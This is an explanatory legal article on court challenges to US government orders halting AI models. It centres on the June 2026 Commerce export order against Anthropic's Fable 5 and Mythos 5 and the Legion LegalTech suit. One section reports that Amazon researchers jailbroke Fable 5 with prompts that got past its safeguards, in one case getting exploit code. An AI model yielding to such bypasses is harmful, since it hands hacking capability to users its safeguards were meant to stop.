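# Court injunctions and emergency procedure in challenges to AI halt orders

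## What a halt order is and how a developer can challenge one

A halt order is a binding government command to stop training, running or offering an AI model. A US developer would challenge one in federal court, and would first ask the court to pause the order while judges decided whether it was lawful. Administrative law, which covers how government agencies act and how courts check them, governs how fast a court could grant that pause and whether an agency can make its order bind at once, before any hearing or public comment. Nearly all of that law developed in disputes over other subjects, such as broadcasting licenses, railroads, deportations and the Navy's sonar. As of December 2026, no US court appears to have ruled on an order to stop a training run, so any account of how such a case would go relies on analogy.

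### Stopping training, withdrawing a model, limiting its users

An order to stop training halts work in a company's data centers before there is a product. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, and nobody outside the company relies on the result while training is under way. The developer loses time and pays for idle chips. The government has to defend the order largely with a forecast of the finished model's dangers, since that model does not exist yet.

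When a developer has to withdraw a model it has already released, customers lose a service they may have built their work around. Officials can also point to what the model has done, and the developer can answer that rival models do the same.

An order that only limits who may use a model may still make it unavailable to everyone. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). A judge weighing the harm from such an order would presumably consider its practical effect as well as its wording.

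Halts can also vary in severity. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, according to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. CyberScoop reports that the bill would let CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, order leading labs to install the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. Throttling might cost a developer far less than a shutdown, and a court could reasonably ask an agency that chose a shutdown why a lesser step would not be enough.

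### Where an agency would get the power

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress has given it. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) that agencies can bind the public with rules that have the force of statutes if Congress has authorized them to. In some industries, Congress has authorized agencies to act in emergencies. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded two Boeing 737 models by emergency order in March 2019.

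The United States has no equivalent general federal statute for stopping an AI system. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from several countries and found no American one specific to AI that grants the power to halt a system in operation. State AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose. An agency that wanted to halt a model would therefore have to rely on a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as controlling exports.

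Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), does not fill the gap. President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026, and it directs officials to set up a voluntary framework. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process for measuring their cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

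That clause withholds authority but does not forbid anything. Section 5(a) leaves intact whatever power an agency already has by law, so an agency that could lawfully have halted a model under an older statute on June 1 could still do so on June 3. A developer also could not sue to enforce the clause, because section 5(c) rules out any enforceable right under the order. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, an essay from the same month, argues that a president could not have created mandatory licensing by signature alone in any case. According to the essay, he would need an existing statute or a new one, and the courts would quickly block an attempt that lacked at least a plausible statutory basis.

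Whether the framework has stayed voluntary is in dispute. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, October 2026) also calls it de facto licensing and notes that the administration had still not released the text. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 models in June at the government's request, under protest, though Perez finds that only voluntary agreements backed the request. A company that gives way to a request will have a harder time showing a judge that the government ordered it to suspend.

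### Rules, orders and what the APA requires of each

If the agency has a statute to rely on, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs its procedure, which depends on whether the agency is making a rule or an order. The U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a rule as an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect" that carries out, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is the final disposition of any other matter, including licensing.

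In ordinary terms, a regulation requiring every lab to stop training above a certain size is a rule, and a letter ordering one lab to switch off one model by Friday looks like an order. But the statutory definition of a rule includes statements of "general or particular" applicability, so a statement aimed at a single company can still be a rule if it sets policy for the future. Both sides would have good reason to dispute the classification.

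To issue a rule, the agency must normally publish a proposal, take written public comments, and publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. It can skip these steps for good cause. The U.S. Code's *Rule making* (2011) section also exempts rules to the extent that they involve a military or foreign affairs function. That exemption is large if the government's case against a model is about foreign adversaries.

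An order has no public comment stage. The APA provides for a trial-like hearing, with evidence and a presiding officer, but only where another statute calls for a decision on the record after a hearing. Otherwise the APA requires little of an agency before an order becomes binding, and a developer who wanted more procedure would have to rely on another statute or the constitutional right to due process. Most of the APA's protections for the target of an order apply afterwards, in court.

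Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the grounds for challenging rules and orders are largely the same. Under section 706, a reviewing court must set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious, violates a constitutional right, exceeds the agency's statutory authority, or skips a procedure the law requires. A halt order should count as agency action because the term includes sanctions, and a sanction includes any "prohibition, requirement, limitation, or other condition affecting the freedom of a person". Corporations count as persons. However, Congress has exempted some programs from the APA. A developer halted under one of those programs may have only an ultra vires claim, which alleges that an official acted wholly outside the power the law gives. Courts allow such claims only in narrow cases.

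### Pausing the order while the case runs

A full ruling on those grounds commonly takes many months, and with a halt order that may be too slow for either side.

If a halt order keeps a developer from using its best model or continuing a training run for a few weeks, competitors may catch up, and winning in court a year later would not restore the developer's lead. Anthropic had restored access to its models by July 1, so the June order was over before any court could have reached a final judgment on it. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the forecasting firm Stratfor, warned that federal limits on releases could slow American labs and help Chinese ones. This is a prediction, but a developer's lawyers would certainly make the same argument.

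The government has the opposite worry, that a judge will lift the halt on a dangerous training run and the run will finish before the final judgment. A court could later order the developer to delete the weights, but that helps only if nobody has copied them, and it can't undo harm the model has already caused. So whichever side wins in the first few weeks may in practice have won the case, whatever the final judgment.

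Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nken v. Holder* (2009) that judges should not have to choose between "justice on the fly" and what may be an "idle ceremony", meaning a careful decision that arrives too late to matter. Interim relief lets them avoid that choice, and a developer could ask for it in three forms.

The quickest form of relief is a temporary restraining order (TRO), a short emergency order that freezes matters until a fuller hearing. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026), governs TROs. A judge can issue one without notifying the government if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before the government could respond, and if the developer's lawyer certifies any efforts to give notice and explains why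 the court should not require it. A TRO issued without notice lasts at most 14 days, but the judge can extend it for a like period for good cause, or for longer if the government consents. The government can ask the court to dissolve it on two days' notice or less.

A preliminary injunction blocks the government's action until the court decides the case. The judge can grant one only after notice to the other side, and in practice after written argument and usually a hearing. Rule 65 also requires a private applicant for a preliminary injunction or temporary restraining order to post security, in an amount the court considers proper, to cover the other side's costs and damages if the order turns out to have been wrong. No one knows what amount would cover the damage if a court wrongly blocked a halt order against a dangerous model.

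A stay pending review temporarily suspends the order itself, leaving officials nothing to enforce, whereas an injunction tells officials what they must or must not do. Under section 705 of the APA, a reviewing court can postpone the effective date of an agency's action or "preserve status or rights" during review, but only as far as necessary to prevent irreparable injury. The power to preserve status or rights could matter a good deal for a halt order that took effect on receipt, since a government lawyer might argue that there is no longer an effective date to postpone.

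Stays and injunctions may also differ in breadth. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people who are not parties to the case. A later essay in Just Security argues that a section 705 stay is a separate remedy that postpones the agency's action for everyone. This difference would decide whether every lab has to sue over a rule covering the whole industry, but it hardly matters for a letter to one lab.

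### The *Winter* and *Nken* tests

The test for a preliminary injunction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), and courts apply the same one to TROs, as Bloomberg Law's *How to File a Preliminary Injunction* notes. Environmental groups had sued over the Navy's sonar training off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals. The lower courts had ordered the Navy, among other things, to shut its sonar off whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court threw out that restriction and one other. A plaintiff, Roberts wrote, must establish four things:

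- that he is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning on the legal claim itself;
- that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, meaning harm that a later judgment or payment could not make good;
- that the balance of equities, the weighing of harm to each side, tips in his favor;
- that an injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had settled for a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Roberts called that too lenient.

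The rest of the opinion is unfavorable to developers. The Court held that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed any irreparable injury the environmental groups might have shown, and it rejected the restrictions on that basis without deciding whether the groups were right about the law. So a plaintiff with a good legal claim can lose at this stage on the last two factors alone. The majority also deferred to senior officers' sworn statements about how the restrictions would affect training, although Roberts added that "military interests do not always trump other considerations".

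*Nken*, decided five months later, concerned a stay. Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, wanted to remain in the United States while a court of appeals reviewed his deportation case. The government argued that he had to satisfy a much stricter test that Congress had written for injunctions against deportation. The Court disagreed because a stay is not an injunction in the usual sense. It applied the traditional factors: whether the applicant has made a strong showing that he is likely to succeed, whether he will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies.

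The two lists overlap heavily, as Roberts acknowledged, but they differ, partly in structure. *Winter* sets out four things that the plaintiff must establish. *Nken* treats them as factors for the court to consider. The first two are "the most critical", and the court turns to the others once the applicant has satisfied those. When the government is the opponent, the court merges the last two factors, treating harm to the government and harm to the public as one question.

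The tests also apply at different stages, and not always at the developer's request. A developer asking a court to suspend the halt order would argue under *Nken*, because the Court there classed temporary relief from an administrative order as a stay. If the developer instead won an injunction, the government could ask a higher court to stay that injunction during the appeal, and the government would then have to make the strong showing. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, confirms that the *Nken* factors remain the stated standard for such requests at the Supreme Court, but complains that the justices rarely explain how they have applied them.

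Government lawyers would surely borrow another point from *Nken*. The Court reasoned that deportation is a serious burden but not automatically an irreparable one, because a person who wins his case can come back. By analogy, a withdrawn model can go back online, and a paused training run can often resume from a saved copy. The developer would reply that it cannot recover the weeks lost to the halt.

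Under both tests, the developer must show early on that it will probably win on the law, but the law is disputed. One view is that an agency cannot halt an AI model unless Congress has clearly given it that power, a requirement known as the major questions doctrine. Another is that existing statutes allow the government to act first in an emergency and answer to a court later. A third view, compatible with either, is that Congress should create a dedicated procedure with its own standards, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) urged in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

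## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The closest thing so far to a US halt order is the restriction that led Anthropic to withdraw two of its newest models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed it by letter on June 12, 2026, telling the company that it needed a license before any foreign national could use them. On its face, the letter restricted access but not training. Anthropic complied within hours. One of its customers sued, but the government lifted the restriction a week later, before any judge ruled on it. The episode is therefore mainly evidence of what an agency will try and how quickly it can act, and whether the order was lawful remains unresolved.

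### From release to restored access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave administration officials a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the new model by finding prompts that got past its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to a source at the company, the government called and gave it 90 minutes to take both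 models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Accounts of the 90-minute deadline differ in a way that would matter in court. Axios reports that the deadline was given in the phone call, more than four hours before the letter. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the customer that later sued alleged that Commerce gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply with the order itself or face penalties. Anthropic wrote only that the order "took effect immediately". If Axios has the sequence right, the deadline came with an oral demand, and the written order that followed allowed no time to comply.

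The restriction covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company's older models stayed available. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, lost access while it was evaluating the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Access returned in stages. On June 26, Lutnick wrote again that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", as Fortune (2026) reported, and he allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. This exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not apply to Fable 5. On June 30, Commerce dropped the license requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5,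 clearing the model’s return*. Users around the world regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Perez points out that existing legal provisions on stopping AI almost entirely lack this kind of staged reopening, in which each step depends on evidence.

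### The is-informed letter and its two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it needs an export license for a stated activity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, has used such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The government does not publish them, and they often come before a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Bloomberg obtained this one and published it on June 16. The letters appeal to the government because, as Rozenshtein explained in Lawfare, they bind the company at once and avoid the delay of notice-and-comment rulemaking.

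The government's internal process is also short. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026).

On the night of June 12, the license requirement had nearly the same effect as a ban for a service with a very large public user base. Anthropic had no license, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. A license requirement is formally milder than a ban because the company can apply for the license.

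He cited two sources of authority, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

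Neither fits well. Section 744.22 covers named countries, but Lutnick's requirement applied to every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying the provision worldwide.

An export-control expert quoted in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, said Commerce had never before used the power in section 4817. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) whether his department had gone through the "interagency and public notice process" in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before it treated the models as an emerging technology. Kessler later testified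 that no interagency review was required, but this is at best a partial answer because he was comparing is-informed letters with license applications, while the members had asked about a step in the statute.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Export law traditionally covers things that leave the country and knowledge that passes to a foreigner. In the second case, called a "deemed export," a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, however, the weights stay on a server and only the answer is sent abroad. To cover that exchange, Commerce had to treat access to the model as a release of the model.

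BIS had taken the opposite position for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Under a 2016 rule, discussed in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, "theoretical or potential access" to a technology is similarly not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power, although legislators sometimes write bills to settle doubts about existing law.

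Lutnick's letter was also new in controlling the models themselves, whereas the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, covered model weights. Export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, but Lutnick did not identify any item for which these models were required.

Commerce could have argued, among other things, that distillation makes access to a model resemble a slow form of transfer. In distillation, a rival lab puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own system on the answers, which may be enough to reproduce much of the model's ability. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese labs do this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the export rules exclude finished programs of ordinary software from deemed exports, even though an engineer can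 laboriously work back from one to something like its source code.

Rozenshtein also suggested that individual answers might count as technology if they contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers, so the theory would better suit a differently worded letter. Rozenshtein thought the government had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". The Harvard essay rates the government's position lower, describing it as novel and uncertain.

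Some of Anthropic's foreign employees work directly with the weights, and Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat access to weights as probably a release of technology. The legal theory was therefore stronger against the company's foreign staff than against its customers. By analogy, BIS might find it easier to keep foreign engineers away from a training run than to keep foreign customers away from the finished model. That could badly slow a run at a lab with many foreign staff, but it would not obviously let BIS order the American engineers to stop.

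### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. The fear was plausible because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with filters added, so if the filters failed, the public would have access to a model the government thought only vetted partners should have. An administration official told Axios that no other model matched Mythos, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could first harden its own defenses.

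Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated when it could have fixed it or paused access, and that the order would never have happened otherwise. Kessler denied that Amazon's warning alone had set policy, telling the committee, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He attributed the decision to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, handled such assessments.

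Anthropic's reply was mostly technical. It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It later tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

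The company also wrote that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied that standard across the industry. It had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government and others before the release. It did not deny that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

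The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this bypass exposed little, but weaker evidence about the next one. Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government has not publicly shown a bypass of Fable 5 that reached the abilities it was worried about. In court, it would also have had to contend with researchers in its own department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

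### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225). It had been building its platform with Fable 5, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion alleged the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the APA. The APA claim was harder to bring because the Export Control Reform Act excludes most action under it from APA review. Lutnick had not cited IEEPA, the main statute behind US economic sanctions, as a ground. Legion invoked it partly because the president may not use it to restrict "informational materials", and argued that Fable and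 its answers qualify. Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud.

Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company cannot regain competitive ground lost during a suspension. It asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction against enforcement in the meantime. The government would presumably have pointed out that Claude Opus 4.8 was still available, and Legion would have needed to show why that older model could not keep it in business for a few weeks.

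Legion first had to have standing. A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a favorable ruling would probably remedy. A developer that receives a halt order meets this test easily. Legion, as a customer, had more to prove because Anthropic was the one that cut off its access. Legion argued that "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" and had merely obeyed under threat of penalties. The Canadian developers strengthened Legion's case. Legion's American staff lost Fable 5 because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, but the order would have shut out the Canadians even if it could. Anthropic had already said it was trying to restore access, so a judge could reasonably expect it to do so once the order was lifted.

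Anthropic did not join the suit. It was already in court with the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. When reporters asked about Legion's case, Anthropic thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter.

A plaintiff also needs a live dispute until the case ends. If events give it what it wanted, the case becomes moot and the court has to dismiss it. Bloomberg Law's *Abacus Contract Extension Makes General Dynamics Challenge Moot* (2026) describes a contractor that sued to stop the government from moving its work to a competitor. The government extended the contract, and the judge dismissed the suit. Legion was in much the same position on July 1, when Fable 5 came back and there was no longer an order to block. It dropped the case that month. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the question had always been whether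 an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Legion could have argued that the case was not moot. When a defendant voluntarily stops the challenged conduct, the case becomes moot only if the defendant can show that it is not reasonably likely to start again. Courts also make an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review", meaning that the challenged action ends before a court can finish reviewing it and the same plaintiff can reasonably expect to face it again. An order that lasted 18 days is easily short enough to qualify. Repetition is harder for a customer to prove, because it has to show that the next order would affect a model it depends on. Anthropic's new safeguards and commitments would have helped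 the government argue that there would be no next order. But Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a "fragile truce", and Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

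## The view that agencies need clear words from Congress

Because Legion dropped its suit, no judge decided whether Commerce had the power it used against Anthropic in June. A developer challenging any halt order issued under today's statutes would probably argue first that the agency lacked the power to issue it. The agency couldn't fix that problem by holding a hearing and issuing the order again, as it could if it had only skipped a required hearing.

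The simplest objection is that Congress wrote the available statutes about exports, foreign property and military supply, and that none of them covers an American company training a model in an American data center. The major questions doctrine strengthens this objection by requiring an agency that claims power of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly authorized it. A broad phrase that might stretch that far is not enough. Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation* calls the doctrine a "shark in the water" that could obstruct action on AI by Congress or the agencies. This overstates the obstacle for Congress, which can usually satisfy the doctrine by writing clearly.

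### Five cases in which broad words failed

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court case about President Trump's tariffs, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government had claimed "broad, expansive power on an uncertain statutory basis" in each earlier case, and that dictionary definitions might have supported the claim each time.

An early example is *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), in which the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate cigarettes. The agency had power over drugs, and although its statute defined these to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", which nicotine does, the Court did not find this sufficient. The agency had denied having the power for decades, and Congress had meanwhile passed separate tobacco laws. The Court did not believe that Congress had given the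 agency power over so large an industry without saying so.

Three of the next four cases arose from the pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped landlords from evicting tenants, relying on its power to make regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Court did not dispute that evictions could spread the virus. But the next sentence of the statute lists measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the Court found control of the rental market too remote from these. The Court put the moratorium's economic impact at nearly $50 billion.

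*NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) concerned a rule requiring workers at large companies, 84 million people in all, to get vaccinated or take weekly tests. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration relied on its duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions", and it also had an express power to issue emergency standards. The Court reasoned that people faced COVID-19 everywhere, so for most workers it was not a workplace hazard, and that the agency had never adopted a similar rule in its half century. So even an express emergency power does not help an agency much if the subject is outside its field.

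In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had authority to set pollution limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". It treated a shift of the whole electricity grid away from coal as such a system. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the word "system" could bear that meaning, but would not read a seldom-used provision as giving the agency power to restructure an industry. The plan was not in force, and Brookings' *As technology races forward* took the Court's willingness to rule anyway as a sign that it was keen to constrain agencies.

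The last of the five, *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), is the closest to an emergency order. Congress had let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programs during a national emergency, and he used that power to cancel $430 billion of debt. The Court read "modify" as permitting only modest adjustments and held that canceling so much debt amounted to creating a new program.

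In *West Virginia*, Justice Neil Gorsuch listed several clues that a claimed power is doubtful: it is new but the statute is old, the government used to read the statute differently, the agency lacks expertise in the subject, or the wording is obscure or very general. Most of these would count against a halt order on a training run. No agency is known to have claimed the power before, and BIS's own advisory opinions on remote use took the opposite position. Expertise is a closer question, since Commerce also houses CAISI, which tests models. Mayer Brown points out that the export rules' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that the word has been there since at least 1996 and so cannot have referred to systems like Fable 5. A government argument based on that word would invite comparison with the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco under the word "drugs".

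### Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading

Under *Chevron* (1984), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's reading persuasive, but they no longer have to accept it just because it is reasonable.

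Under the old rule, Commerce could have argued that "release" is ambiguous and that treating access to a model as a release was one permissible reading. After *Loper Bright*, it would have to convince a judge that this is the best reading. A developer can rely on *Loper Bright* even if the court finds that the major questions doctrine does not apply.

*Loper Bright* applies only to the meaning of statutes, so courts still defer under the APA to an agency's findings of fact, such as what a model can do. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion, and courts must then respect that grant as long as the agency stays within it.

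### The tariff ruling of 2026

*Learning Resources* tested the clear-words view against a president acting in a declared emergency. Trump had cited drug trafficking and trade deficits to impose tariffs on most of the world under IEEPA, the sanctions statute. The Act lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, with sixteen other words separating those two terms in the text. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the Act does not authorize tariffs.

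The six agreed on a fairly ordinary reading of the text. IEEPA has nine verbs, including "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", and none refers to taxing. Congress had always used words like "duty" when it delegated tariff powers. In almost fifty years, no president had found a tariff power in IEEPA.

The six justices in the majority did not agree about the major questions doctrine. Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on it. Justice Elena Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because the usual tools of interpretation gave the same answer. Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes three camps on the Court. *Special Analysis*, by the law firm Hunton, finds the justices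 divided even over whether the doctrine exists.

Gorsuch and Barrett disagree about what the doctrine is. Barrett has compared it to common sense about instructions. If a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun, an overnight trip to an amusement park goes too far, even though it is fun. Gorsuch replied that the babysitter loses because she is using somebody else's authority, and that the doctrine similarly protects Congress's constitutional role as lawmaker. The difference could matter for a halt order because Barrett's version leaves more room for context, and a judge who followed it might give some weight to how dangerous the model looked.

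The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes. Roberts rejected this, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis. Gorsuch added an 1841 English case, which held that the manager of a mine needed express authority to borrow money on the owners' credit, even in a sudden emergency. Only three justices signed these passages, but a majority in *Nebraska* had already applied the doctrine in refusing to read a different emergency statute broadly. Lower courts are therefore unlikely to accept an exception for emergencies.

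Roberts wrote that an exception for foreign affairs made "little sense when it comes to tariffs", because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone in peacetime. He did not decide how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch on foreign affairs.

### Whether existing statutes reach a domestic training run

The Institute for Law & AI's July 2024 memo, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, lists IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and the export rules among the most promising existing authorities for overseeing frontier AI. It also concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing models would "almost certainly require new legislation". The memo covers oversight in general, and these authorities fit a halt to training less well.

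**IEEPA.** The tariff ruling is of limited help to a developer here. Tariffs failed because no verb in the Act covered them, but a halt order is a prohibition, and "prohibit" is one of the Act's verbs. The dispute would be over what the president may prohibit. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* applies the power to dealings in "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The president can use it only against an unusual and extraordinary threat whose source is "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and has to declare a national emergency about that threat, with a new declaration for each new threat.

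An American developer training on its own chips does not obviously meet either condition. Government lawyers would look for a foreign interest in the run, such as a foreign customer who had paid in advance for the model or a foreign owner of leased equipment. A foreign shareholder would be a weaker basis, since shareholders own shares and not the company's weights, though Treasury's sanctions rules define an interest very broadly, to include indirect ones. The lawyers would also describe the threat as foreign hackers or armies getting hold of the model. But if links like these were enough, IEEPA would let a president stop work at almost any large American company, and a judge who followed Roberts would treat that as a reason to reject the government's reading. IEEPA would fit far better if a foreign company were renting the data center.

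The exemption for "informational materials" that Legion invoked protects only imports and exports. It might cover answers sent to a user in Toronto, but it offers little protection for a training run conducted entirely in Virginia.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies perform defense contracts ahead of others and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to whatever extent "he shall deem necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" (Section 4511 of the U.S. Code). It does not require a foreign threat. A data center is a facility, so the government could plausibly assign a developer's chips to a military project, which would stop the training run that was using them.

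An order to leave the chips idle is harder to call an allocation, because nobody receives anything. Commerce's regulations under the Defense Production Act do describe a type of allocation order that can require a company to stop making an item or using a facility, though after *Loper Bright* a judge need not accept that reading. The Act's language about discretion probably helps the government more. In *Learning Resources*, the majority distinguished a 1976 decision upholding fees on oil imports, partly because the statute in that case let the president take such action "as he deems necessary" and IEEPA has no such phrase. The Defense Production Act's wording is almost the same as that of the statute in the 1976 case.

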